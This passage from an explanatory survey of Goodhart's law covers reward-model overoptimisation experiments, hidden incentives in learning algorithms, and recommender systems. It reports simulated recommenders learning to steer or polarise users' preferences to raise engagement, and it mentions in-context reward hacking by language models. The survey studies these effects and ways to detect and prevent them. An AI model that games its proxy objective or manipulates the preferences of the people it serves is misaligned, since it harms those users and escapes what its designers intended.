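Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives a condition for unlimited harm. Ignoring the floors, the set of feasible states whose value is at least some chosen amount must be *compact*, whatever the amount. This roughly means that no feature can rise or fall forever within the set. For any given level of true value, a low enough floor under an omitted feature then guarantees that optimisation will eventually push the true value below that level.

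Neth accepts the mathematics but argues that compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak, because it holds in the two-feature example whether optimisation does harm or good. The theorem shows only that optimisation would do harm if the floor were low enough, and in the example the floor at zero limits the damage. Compactness is also too strong, because it rules out every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth maps the values of the states in the example into the range between 0 and 1, keeping their ranking the same. Optimising *x* does the same kind of damage as before, but compactness no longer holds.

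Neth proposes two replacements. Under *Minimal Balance*, at least one omitted feature is above its floor in the best feasible state, so optimising the proxy can't lead to that state. Under *Actual Balance*, some omitted feature is above its floor today, and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today's, so optimising the proxy ends in a loss. In the two-feature example, optimising the proxy always ends about 2.4 short of the best possible value, 6.64. That is a loss of 1.75 when starting from the better page and a gain of 0.25 when starting from the worse one.

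Actual Balance comes close to assuming what it is meant to explain, but designers can still use it to ask whether readers would be worse off than now with no informative stories at all, whatever they got in exchange. If they would, and if the software can push the page that far, the proxy will eventually do harm. Proxies can do good before that point, so Neth doesn't conclude that people should give them up. He concludes that decision theory is hard to apply, because a function that captures everything people value is too complicated to write down, and one simple enough to maximise will often fail if maximised hard enough.

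Later work finds that a proxy can fail without omitting anything. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to an agent whose objective includes all the features people care about, and finds conditions under which disastrous proxies still exist. This doesn't show that training is likely to produce one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes the more specific mistake of rewarding a step towards a goal as if it were valuable in itself. In its main example, the agent receives a small penalty for as long as it waits in an intermediate state. Reaching the goal earns a large reward but sends the agent back to an ordinary state for a very long time. If the proxy gives even a modest reward for being in the intermediate state, the policy with the highest average proxy score stays there and incurs the penalty forever.

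### The reward-model experiments

These models are all theoretical. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. It picked the better answer in each pair it was shown. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons to serve as proxies. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and tracked the gold model's scores.

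The gold score rose and then fell. Write *d* for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original one, and set the original model's gold score to zero. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-*n*: gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(α − β log *d*)

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. Here α measures how fast the score climbs at first, and β how strongly optimisation undermines it later. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

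The formulas also imply how far past the peak optimisation must go before it does actual harm. For best-of-*n*, the gold score returns to zero at twice the *d* of the peak. The divergence grows only with the logarithm of *n*, so if the peak came at 100 candidates, the editor would have to search through about five million before the answers were no better than the original model's. For reinforcement learning, the score returns to zero at about 2.7 times the *d* of the peak. These figures are extrapolated from the fitted curves, but they suggest a wide range in which more optimisation makes the answers worse, though still better than the original model's.

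Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced its later decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies learned almost nothing. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but didn't overoptimise more. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for a similar effect, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimisation pressure across methods. A KL penalty had only the same effect as stopping earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

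The main caveat is that the "true" score also came from a model. If the gold model and the proxy both overrated confident but wrong answers, for example, optimisation could exploit that shared weakness and the gold score would rise. The experiment shows how one learned score diverges from another, and the gap between a learned score and people's real preferences could be larger.

As Gao and colleagues point out, independent, bell-shaped errors can't explain the decline, because the target would then keep rising with the proxy. Kwa and colleagues, who found no clear sign of heavy tails, suspect that error and target depend on each other, so that answers with very high errors also have features that people dislike. Wang and colleagues offer the compatible explanation that strong optimisation leads to kinds of answer that were rare in the proxy's training data, and that superficial signs of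 quality dominate the scores of those answers.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They asked how the best achievable gain depends on the amount of data, a relationship Gao and colleagues had been unable to describe cleanly. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers to each.

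The peak gain grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were proportional to that square root, 500 times as much data would raise it by only 40%. The pattern held when noise in the gold model's choices reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, the logarithm without the square root fitted about equally well. The theory behind the result implies that the number of candidates worth searching grows at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons, and that searching more candidates than this risks overoptimisation. But the gold score came from a model, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

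The position paper *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance and that strong Goodhart is plausibly the default. The experiments are some evidence against the first claim, since the curves were regular enough to predict. But the researchers could fit those curves only because they had a gold score. Nobody has one for a reader's real preferences, so the claim largely holds for systems that learn about people. The second claim has less support. The paper points out that the known guarantees of a good outcome need narrow conditions, but the proofs of harm need special conditions too.

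### The condition for collapse, and proxies that survive

One graph can summarise all these results. It plots the proxy score along the bottom and the average target value among candidates with that score up the side. Harder optimisation selects candidates further to the right. This helps as long as the line rises over the scores that the system can reach, even if the target value is lower than hoped. The line falls back to the average for all candidates if the highest scores come mostly from something unrelated to the target, such as a broken click counter. It falls below that average if they come from something associated with a low target value, such as deception or sacrificing a feature that the proxy omits. A proxy therefore fails under harder optimisation if the system can reach scores beyond the point where the line stops rising.

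With some proxies, harder optimisation keeps helping. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of the target and has a light enough tail, and the target has no upper limit, the average target rises without limit as optimisation increases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that a proxy can even track the target better under harder optimisation. If both target and error follow power laws and the target has the heavier tail, the correlation between proxy and target among the top scorers approaches 1, because an extreme score then usually comes from an extreme target. This applies to a publisher who is looking for the rare book that outsells the rest a thousandfold and whose forecasts have only modest errors.

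Leaving a valuable feature out of the proxy doesn't always do harm either. In another of Neth's examples, *x* and *y* draw equally on a shared budget of 5, but *y* is worth twice as much. Optimising a proxy that counts only *y* reduces *x* to its minimum, which is also the best choice when both features are counted.

The optimizer's curse disappears if the score is the best estimate of the target given all the evidence. Aouad and colleagues use such a proxy in their proofs. The items it selects have an average target equal to their average score, however hard the selection. In the example without faults, the editor could get this result by halving every score. She would choose the same story out of 100 and correctly expect it to be worth 1.77. With faulty counters, she would treat a score of 900,000 as a sign of a fault, estimate the story's worth at about zero and choose another. To do that,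 she would need to know roughly how often counters fail and by how much.

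## What do the smallest experiments show?

A recommender may steer its readers because its training favoured steering, or only as a side effect of showing them things. The two causes are hard to tell apart on a live platform, so Krueger and colleagues built three artificial environments in which the difference should be visible. Two are very small and contain no people, only a pair of random numbers in one and a simple game in the other. The third is a toy news service.

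### Hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* if it is present but not revealed. For example, a program would do better on a test if it memorised the answers, but it never learns to because engineers keep the test out of the training data. Hiding an incentive is different from forbidding the behaviour, because a recommender with no incentive to change its readers also has no incentive to keep them as they are. Krueger and colleagues count this as an advantage, since people sometimes change their minds for good reasons.

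Making a learner myopic should hide the incentive to change people, because the gain from changing them comes only later. This is hard to check in a realistic setting, because a learner that doesn't change people may have failed to discover how. In a very small environment the strategy is easy to find, so if a learner ignores it, the incentive is probably hidden from it. Krueger and colleagues call their two smallest environments *unit tests*, a programmer's term for short checks of a single piece of software. A learning algorithm passes if it behaves as though the incentive were absent.

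### Predicting two numbers

In the supervised test, the learner predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. The second number always has a variance of 1. The first has a variance of σ² while a hidden switch is on and is exactly zero while the switch is off. The switch is off at the next step only if the learner's current prediction for the second number is above 0.5.

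Predicting just above 0.5 instead of 0 adds about 0.5², or 0.25, to the expected squared error on the second number. But it also removes the variance of the first number at the next step, which lowers the expected loss by σ². Steering therefore reduces the total expected loss whenever σ² is greater than 0.25. If σ² is 1, a learner that always predicts zero has a total expected loss of 2 per step, while one that always predicts slightly more than 0.5 for the second number has a loss of about 1.25. The second learner predicts the second number worse and makes the same prediction for the first, so its whole improvement comes from making the first number easier to predict.

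The basic learner in this test uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each prediction in the direction that lowers the current loss. On average, these adjustments pull the second prediction towards zero. The calculation does not include that prediction's effect on the next step's variance, so the learner should pass the test, and in the experiments it did.

### A game against one's own past

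The other unit test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both would do better if both cooperated. In this version, the learner plays each round against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, whatever the previous move was, but lowers the next reward by a full point. A learner that always defects therefore gets −0.5 per round, compared with 0 for one that always cooperates.

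Cooperating corresponds to steering, since it gives up some reward now for a better position later. A supposedly myopic learner therefore passes the test by defecting, even though people usually consider cooperation the morally better choice. The basic learner had one adjustable number, which set its probability of defecting. Krueger and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes an action more likely if it brought a high reward, and gave future rewards no weight. It learned to defect, as intended.

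### Adding an outer loop

Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced this method as a more efficient way to choose a learner's *hyperparameters*, which are settings that ordinary training does not change. One example is the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment during training.

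The method starts with a population of learners that have different hyperparameters and different initial *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. Each learner trains separately for a while, and the program then measures its performance. If a learner is doing badly, the program replaces its weights and hyperparameters with those of a better one, makes small random changes to the copied hyperparameters, and resumes training. This cycle repeats many times within a single run. Jaderberg and colleagues used the method for game-playing, machine translation and image generation, and were not trying to influence people.

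In Krueger and colleagues' version, after every *interval* of *T* training steps, the program ranks the learners by their loss or reward on the last step and replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Ordinary training is the *inner loop* and this selection is the *outer loop*.

*Non-myopia stories* uses an example of 100 stamp-collecting programs to illustrate why the outer loop matters. The inner loop updates each program by gradient descent every 10 days, and the outer loop replaces the 50 worst programs with copies of the 50 best every 50 days. A program that gives up some stamps in the first 10 days to collect many more in the next 40 does badly by the inner loop's standard but well by the outer loop's.

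In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that has been cooperating for some time gets 0 on the last step of an interval, while one that has been defecting gets −0.5. The outer loop therefore copies the cooperator, even though the inner loop pushes every learner towards defection. Copying the weights matters because it spreads the behaviour itself, whereas a method that tuned only the learning rate would have much less control over what the learners do.

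With this outer loop, learners that had passed both tests often failed them, even though the loss and rewards were unchanged. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners in the game. Failures were more common in larger populations, which are more likely to include an exceptional learner for the outer loop to copy. Shorter intervals also led to more failures because the outer loop acted more often.

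The effect of short intervals is surprising because they shorten the outer loop's horizon. Learners could fail even with an interval of one step, when the outer loop's horizon extends no further than the inner loop's. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection exploits a correlation. A learner that is cooperating now was probably cooperating one step ago, so its current reward tends to be higher.

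In one example, five learners all cooperate and get 0. One of them switches to defecting and gets 0.5, so the program replaces another learner with a copy of it. In the next round the new copy gets 0.5, but the original defector now plays against its own defection and gets −0.5. Each defector has one good round and then ranks below the cooperators, so selection soon begins to replace it.

Two further experiments separated this effect from looking ahead. In one, the outer loop adjusted the learners with REINFORCE to maximise their total reward over the interval. The learners then cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step, which suggests that looking ahead can be enough by itself. The other had no outer loop and used a different learning algorithm, Q-learning.

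### Why Q-learning sometimes fails

Q-learning estimates how much reward each action brings and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. Krueger and colleagues again gave future rewards no weight, and they had the learner explore by choosing an action at random 10% of the time.

If the learner's previous move were equally likely to be either action, defecting would bring 0 on average and cooperating −0.5, so it would learn to defect. But the learner usually repeats its previous move, so cooperating mostly brings 0 while it is mostly cooperating, and defecting mostly brings −0.5 during a run of defections. Its estimates of the two actions' values can therefore stay close together, and it may keep cooperating most of the time.

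This happened in three of the first five runs, where the learner cooperated 80–90% of the time, and in 10 of 30 runs altogether. Both estimates then stayed around −0.07. The behaviour persisted when Krueger and colleagues extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000, though they don't claim to have proved that it would last forever.

Krueger and colleagues gave the learner one invented memory of defecting after a defection, and set its previous move to cooperation. Without a start of this kind, it always learned to defect. The failures show that giving future rewards no weight doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but the one-in-three failure rate doesn't estimate how often Q-learning would fail in ordinary use.

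The theory in Bell, Linsefors and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* helps explain the result. It covers environments in which the outcome depends on both the agent's action and its *policy*, the general rule it uses to choose actions. One example is Newcomb's problem, a philosophical puzzle in which a predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if he expects the player not to take a smaller sum from another box. The paper's rewards for this puzzle are those of the prisoner's dilemma test multiplied by ten, plus ten. The predictor's forecast takes the place of the previous move.

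Bell and colleagues call a policy *ratifiable* if every action it takes is the best one available, given that the agent follows that policy. Always cooperating isn't ratifiable, because an agent that always cooperates could get 0.5 instead of 0 by defecting. They prove that algorithms like Q-learning can't settle permanently on a policy that isn't ratifiable if they keep trying every action, explore less and less often, and estimate rewards accurately in the long run. They also show that some learners never settle on any policy, even though the frequencies of their actions may become steady. The failed Q-learning runs look similar, although those learners never reduced their exploration. A learner that stops exploring too soon could also get stuck on cooperation, because it would never find out what reward it would now get by defecting.

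Researchers are still working on environments like these. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the result of Bell and colleagues as a reason to evaluate whole policies more directly. That is sensible if the designer wants the highest long-run reward, but not if the incentive is meant to stay hidden, because a learner that compared policies by their average reward would choose to cooperate and so fail the unit test.

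### The toy news service

The simulated news service has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, the simulation selects a user type, with more loyal types appearing more often. A small neural network predicts which type of article the user will click and puts one at the top of the page.

The user type's interest in the top article's topic then rises slightly, and its other interests fall in proportion. Krueger and colleagues base this rule on the *illusory truth effect*, people's tendency to find a claim more believable when they have seen it before. The user type's loyalty also changes in proportion to its interest in the top article, on the assumption that people return to services that suit them.

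The loyalty rule can quickly change the mix of users. A user type that is one point more loyal than another appears about 2.7 times as often. A type can gain that point in about 33 visits if its interest in the top article is as high as the simulation allows. Types that the recommender serves well early therefore appear more often, which gives the recommender more chances to increase their loyalty.

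Both steering and selection can make the recommender's job easier in this environment, and Krueger and colleagues measured them separately. They measured changes in interests by the *cosine distance* between each user type's initial and current interests, which is zero if the relative strengths of the interests haven't changed and grows as they diverge. They measured changes in the user base by the KL divergence between the initial and current shares of the user types.

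Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without it, using matching random seeds. Each trial had 20 learners, each with its own copy of the simulated population, identical at the start. In the trials with population-based training, the program replaced the least accurate learners with copies of the most accurate ones every ten steps, without adjusting any hyperparameters.

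Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, and users' interests changed more and faster. The user base also changed faster, typically shrinking to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

Some of the extra drift could have occurred without any incentive to steer users, because an accurate recommender keeps showing each user type its favourite kind of article, which strengthens the preference under the rules of the simulation. Krueger and colleagues therefore also compared drift at equal levels of accuracy. Selection was associated with more drift than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%, and with less drift at low accuracy. They conclude that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive.

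That is plausible, but equal accuracy isn't a perfect control, because two recommenders may reach it by different combinations of learning and steering. The results also held only when the user types were about equally common at the start and loyalty changed faster than interests.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping* as a remedy. Several learners train in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and move to a different copy after every step. If there are more copies than steps between rounds of selection, each learner reaches the next round without returning to a copy it has already influenced.

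In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that cooperates leaves a better position for the learner that replaces it. The replacement may be a defector, which then scores 0.5, while the cooperator may move to a copy of the game that a defector has just left and score −1. If cooperators and defectors are equally likely to arrive in a good position, defectors score half a point more on average, so selection no longer favours cooperation.

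Context swapping reduced failures in both unit tests to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten learners with an interval of one step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also stopped Q-learning from settling into mostly cooperative behaviour in all the runs.

The method didn't work in the toy news service. When population-based training was used, the method had no significant effect on the speed or extent of the drift. Without that training, it mainly hampered learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this environment because the simulated populations start out identical but soon need different recommendations.

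Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, repeated the experiment with some changes and 100 random seeds. Context swapping reduced the drift in interests at first because it slowed learning, but by the end the drift was greater than without swapping. This was because training on varied populations had made the recommenders more accurate, and accurate recommenders strengthen existing preferences more. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that each recommender eventually returns to the populations it has influenced, so swapping weakens the incentive to steer but doesn't remove it.

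Farquhar and colleagues also had the outer loop select recommenders using a score designed to ignore any benefit from changed preferences. Interests drifted less than with ordinary selection, and accuracy was about the same. This is better evidence than the original comparison that the incentive mattered, because they changed the incentive directly. But a good deal of drift remained, and even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some.

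### What built-in influence can prove

Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the influence into their simulation. Its users always become more interested in whatever is at the top of the page, so we can't infer from the results whether real readers do, or by how much. They also don't show how common steering is on real platforms.

The smallest experiments show that the choice of training method can determine whether a system steers, even if its score stays the same. A small artificial example is enough to establish that this is possible. An engineer can't conclude that a recommender has no tendency to steer just because each update rewards only immediate accuracy. If the company also tests several versions on live readers and keeps the most accurate, that comparison is an outer training loop.

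Failing a unit test is more informative than passing one. A failure proves that an algorithm can act on the incentive in at least one setting, but an algorithm that passes may still behave differently in a richer environment. Context swapping, for example, worked well in both unit tests but failed in the toy news service. Population-based training caused problems in both kinds of environment, which is some evidence that the tests can give a useful warning, though it comes from only one algorithm.

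The tests also examine how a system learns during training, but a finished system can influence its own future inputs. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) studied language models whose outputs change the world and so affect what the models produce next. They found that, during use, such models can cause harmful side effects as they pursue an objective.

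Some researchers now make systems short-sighted on purpose. *MONA* (2025), a training method from Google DeepMind, combines short-sighted optimisation with far-sighted approval to prevent an agent from learning undesirable multi-step plans. The unit tests suggest that selecting whichever of the resulting agents has the best long-run reward could bring back the incentive that the training had hidden.

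Many recommenders aren't meant to be myopic. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) points out that a recommender trained for long-term results has a direct incentive to change its users' preferences, even without an outer loop.

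## What happens to simulated users when a recommender plans ahead?

Carroll and colleagues tested this incentive on simulated users, whose preferences they could look up at every step. They trained one recommender by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a series of recommendations, and compared it with one that considered only the next recommendation.

### Preferences on a circle

The simulation represents each user's preferences and each item of content as directions on a circle. Engagement, the value of an item to a user, is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. It is 1 when they match exactly, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The 36 types of content are spaced ten degrees apart.

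At each step, the recommender shows the user a *slate*, which is a mix of content types, and she chooses one item. The probability that she chooses a given type is proportional to

(the type's share of the slate) × exp(β × engagement)

where β measures how closely her choices follow her preferences. If β is zero, she picks at random from the slate. The higher it is, the more reliably she picks what suits her.

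β depends on what the user prefers, with a low peak of 1 at 80° and a high peak of 4 at 270°. By this formula, a user at 80° who chooses from an even mix of all 36 types has an average engagement of 0.45, and her choice has an entropy of 4.87 bits. For a user at 270°, the figures are 0.86 and 3.69 bits. A recommender that moves people to 270° therefore makes them more predictable and more engaged, which is the situation Russell described in his argument about clicks.

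The simulated users drift towards convenient preferences, as in an economic theory where people partly choose what to like. Each user expects future slates to exaggerate the present one, so if one type of content is twice as common as another today, she expects it to be eight times as common in future. She then tends to adopt preferences that such slates would satisfy, although she gives 90% of the weight to the preferences she already has. The users all start at around 130°, much closer to the low peak than to the high one.

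### Three ways to score the same choices

Engagement metrics score each item by the user's preferences at that moment, so a recommender can replace her tastes entirely and still score well. Carroll and colleagues therefore also scored the same choices by the preferences she had at the start. A third score allows for *natural preference shifts*, the changes that would have occurred if she had seen random recommendations. Ideally, natural shifts would be those of someone who could see and take in all available content. Random recommendations are a rough substitute, but they prevent the recommender from deciding what she sees. In this simulation, they mostly let users drift towards 80°.

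The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated users. The penalised recommenders had a modified training objective.

| Recommender | Engagement | By initial preferences | By natural shifts | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Planning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Planning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

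The planner got 31% more engagement than the myopic recommender by moving users to the region where they act less randomly. Their choices there had no net value to them when judged by their initial preferences, and negative net value when judged by the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations.

The myopic recommender, which doesn't plan ahead, moved users in the same direction, though less far. Its engagement was almost two-thirds lower when measured against the users' initial preferences.

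### How the penalty works

The penalty is the amount of engagement that disappears under the other two standards. If *E* is engagement, *I* the score by initial preferences and *N* the score by natural shifts, the new objective is

*E* − ν₁(*E* − *I*) − ν₂(*E* − *N*)

where ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the two penalties. For the unpenalised planner, *E* − *I* is 7.57 and *E* − *N* is 8.58, so both penalties would be heavy. Carroll and colleagues gave the three scores equal weight, which corresponds to setting both constants to one third. The objective is then (*E* + *I* + *N*)/3, a third of the sum in the table's last column.

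The penalised planner was trained to maximise the total, so its winning score shows that the training worked but isn't independent evidence that users were better off. The comparison between the two unpenalised recommenders is more informative, since neither was trained on the extra measures. The recommender with higher engagement did worse by both of the other standards.

The penalty also cut the planner's engagement by 30%, to below that of the ordinary myopic recommender, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. The planner's score by initial preferences (6.21) is also higher than its engagement (5.28), which means that users' choices suited their old preferences better than their current ones. *E* − *I* is therefore negative, so the "penalty" has become a bonus for serving users' old preferences. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would want a system that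 tries to keep preferences fixed, and they combined several standards partly for that reason.

They also say that they chose a setting in which a planner would act on its incentive to manipulate users. They put the region of highest engagement far from where the users started, and made preferences flexible enough for a recommender to move users there. The users also had to choose something from every slate and could never leave, whereas a real reader who disliked the recommendations along the way might cancel her subscription before engagement rose. The experiment therefore shows only that ordinary reinforcement learning can find a way to increase engagement by changing users' preferences when one exists.

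### Estimating preferences from choices

A real company can't look up its users' preferences, so Carroll and colleagues also developed a way to estimate them. A neural network uses the slates a user has seen and the items she chose to produce a probability distribution over her current preferences. The choice formula converts this distribution into a prediction of what she will pick from the next slate. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit users' actual choices, so it doesn't require data on their true preferences.

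The network can then forecast the effects of a recommender that nobody has used yet. The new recommender produces a slate, the network simulates the user's choice, and the program adds both to her history and repeats the process. Averaging many runs gives a forecast of how her preferences would change. To estimate natural shifts in a particular user's preferences, the program infers her probable initial preferences from her later choices, then simulates her choices from random slates starting there.

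Carroll and colleagues trained the network on 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each. On another 2,500 histories, the network estimated preferences almost as well as an exact calculation that used the true rules of preference change. But the method has to assume a formula for how users choose based on their preferences, because different preferences can lead to the same choices. The estimates were still good when this formula was moderately wrong, but got worse when it was further from the truth.

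A more serious weakness appeared when they used the network to judge the recommenders. It overestimated the unpenalised planner's score by initial preferences (1.28, when the true figure was −0.08) and by natural shifts (2.05 instead of −1.09). Its estimate of the sum was 8.91, when the true sum was 6.33. For the penalised planner, it underestimated the sum, giving 14.87 instead of 16.05.

The network still ranked the penalised planner far above the unpenalised one, which is what a company would most need to know. But it overrated the recommender that changed people most. This may be an example of extremal Goodhart. Most of the training histories came from random or nearly random slates, so few of them showed users whom a recommender had pushed steadily in one direction.

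### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied the same incentive in a simulation of political news. They call user tampering *learnable* if a recommender can change a user's preferences and would earn more reward by doing so. A recommender *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one situation, it has learned to make different recommendations from those it would have learned to make if recommendations didn't affect preferences. This second definition is so broad that even a myopic recommender could meet it, by adapting to users whose preferences it had already changed by accident.

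In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and gets one point per click. A "strong left" user, for example, clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Whenever she sees a right-wing post, her probability of clicking on left-wing posts rises by a random percentage, up to a limit of 75%. Right-wing users react to left-wing posts in the same way, and centrists don't react at all. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on experiments in which exposure to opposing views made some social media users more polarised, but they stress that it is a great simplification.

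Polarising her can increase her total clicks. Showing her a right-wing post instead of a left-wing one lowers the expected clicks from that recommendation by 0.3. If it is the first of the 30 recommendations, it makes up for this loss as long as it raises her probability of clicking on each of the remaining 29 from 40% to just over 41%. With only six recommendations left, the probability would have to rise to 45%.

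The recommender used Q-learning, this time with almost full weight on future rewards, and it learned to polarise users early. With left-wing users, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing posts in the first quarter of the series, which revealed the user's type. It then showed mainly right-wing posts, although few users clicked on them, and switched to left-wing posts for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed centrists what they liked. The same pattern appeared with types of user that were not in its training.

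A much simpler program earned about as many clicks by recommending its first ten posts at random and then keeping to whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because the learner adopted the harmful strategy every time they retrained it, even though a strategy without deliberate polarisation did nearly as well. But about a third of the simpler program's random posts came from the opposing side, so it also polarised people. The similar totals therefore don't show how many clicks a recommender would lose by avoiding polarisation altogether.

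### Narrowing without a plan

A recommender can also narrow people's tastes without looking ahead. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses a common type of algorithm that assumes preferences never change. It estimates a user's preferences from all her past ratings and recommends each item with a probability proportional to exp(*a* × predicted rating). The higher *a* is, the more the algorithm recommends items she is predicted to like (*exploitation*) instead of trying a wider range (*exploration*). In the paper's model, each recommendation moves her preferences towards the recommended item, by smaller amounts over time.

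Lankireddy and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the algorithm eventually learns the user's preferences correctly despite its false assumption. By then, her preferences have changed too. They can settle only where they match the average of the items the algorithm recommends to someone with those preferences. This resembles a performatively stable model, in which retraining changes nothing because people already behave as the model predicts.

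In a version with only two items, news and sport, suppose a simulated user's rating of each item equals its share of her preferences, plus some noise. If *a* is 1, her preferences end up evenly divided, whatever they were at first. If *a* is 3, they end up at about 93% for one item and 7% for the other. The prediction error is the same in both cases, since only the noise remains, so an engineer who watched only that error would not see the difference. But the average rating is 0.87 in the second case and only 0.5 in the first, so a company that chose the setting with the higher ratings would choose the one that narrows her tastes.

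Lankireddy and colleagues also conclude that algorithms which exploit more can polarise preferences. Their model, too, assumes that the algorithm influences preferences.

### Language models as users

Some recent simulations replace such a rule with a language model that plays each user. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated about 5,000 buyers of office products and 19,000 buyers of toys this way. The language model first wrote a profile of each buyer from a real Amazon purchase history. In each of 15 rounds, it chose one of five recommended items for each buyer, and the recommender then retrained on everyone's choices. Every five rounds, the language model also revised the profiles. None of the four recommenders used reinforcement learning, so this study also tests feedback without planning.

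For office products, all four recommenders ended up showing each buyer a narrower range of categories than at the start. How much different buyers' lists overlapped varied widely between recommenders. With SASRec, a conventional recommender that scores each item separately, the average overlap at the end was 0.223, or a little under two shared items in each list of five. With OneRec, which generates a code for each recommended item step by step, it was 0.064. For toys, by contrast, the variety of OneRec's recommendations at the finest level of category stayed about 50% above its starting level.

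These figures measure what the simulated buyers saw, not what they wanted. Yang and colleagues ran each configuration only once and did not calibrate the buyers against real behaviour, so they present the results as comparisons between recommenders rather than estimates of real narrowing. They also used the same language model to simulate every buyer, and its biases may have made the buyers more alike.

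Designers often give each simulated user an activity level and assume that it affects only how long she browses. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) finds that it also changes what she likes, which distorts evaluations based on her satisfaction.

Errors of this kind matter more if the recommender is also trained on the simulated users. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a survey of recommender systems built around AI agents, describes work that uses language-model users to generate training data for reinforcement learning. A planner trained this way may learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. Carroll and colleagues saw signs of this with their much simpler network. When they trained an unpenalised planner on the network's simulated choices, the network estimated the planner's total score at 7.17, more than twice the true score of 3.36.

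## What has been measured on real recommendation platforms?

Researchers who study real platforms rely on what people click, what they say in surveys, and how their clicks and answers differ when the recommendations differ. They need this evidence because they can't observe people's preferences directly and don't know the rule by which those preferences change, whereas in a simulation the programmer sets that rule.

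Critics of recommender systems tend to treat three claims as one, though each needs its own evidence. The first is that *engagement*, meaning the clicks, viewing time, replies and other actions that platforms count, diverges from what users say they value. The second is that recommendations narrow what people consume. The third, and most serious, is that recommendations change people's preferences or beliefs. A woman can spend an evening on videos she regrets without her tastes narrowing, and a man who listens only to crime podcasts may always have wanted to. Researchers have good evidence that engagement and stated preferences can diverge, mixed evidence about narrowing, and conflicting evidence about whether recommendations change preferences or beliefs.

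### How YouTube and Facebook changed their proxies

In 2011, YouTube optimised its recommendations for clicks and views. According to Social Media Today, YouTube's Alves later conceded that this may have encouraged sensational titles and thumbnails, which got people to start a video but didn't leave them very satisfied. Video makers who knew how videos were ranked could exploit the ranking, which is adversarial Goodhart.

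YouTube then changed its search results and suggestions to favour videos that people kept watching over those they clicked and abandoned. Watch time was probably a better sign of satisfaction than clicks, but the company also wanted more of it for its own sake. When it announced the change, YouTube said that people watched over 4 billion hours of its videos a month, but that it had a lot of growing to do because the average household also watched several hours of television a day.

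Watch time can mislead too. Beaupré, a director at YouTube, gave an interviewer the example of a viewer who keeps watching a video for a payoff that never comes. "No metric on its own is a good indicator of value," he said, according to PPC Land. YouTube therefore also asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime".

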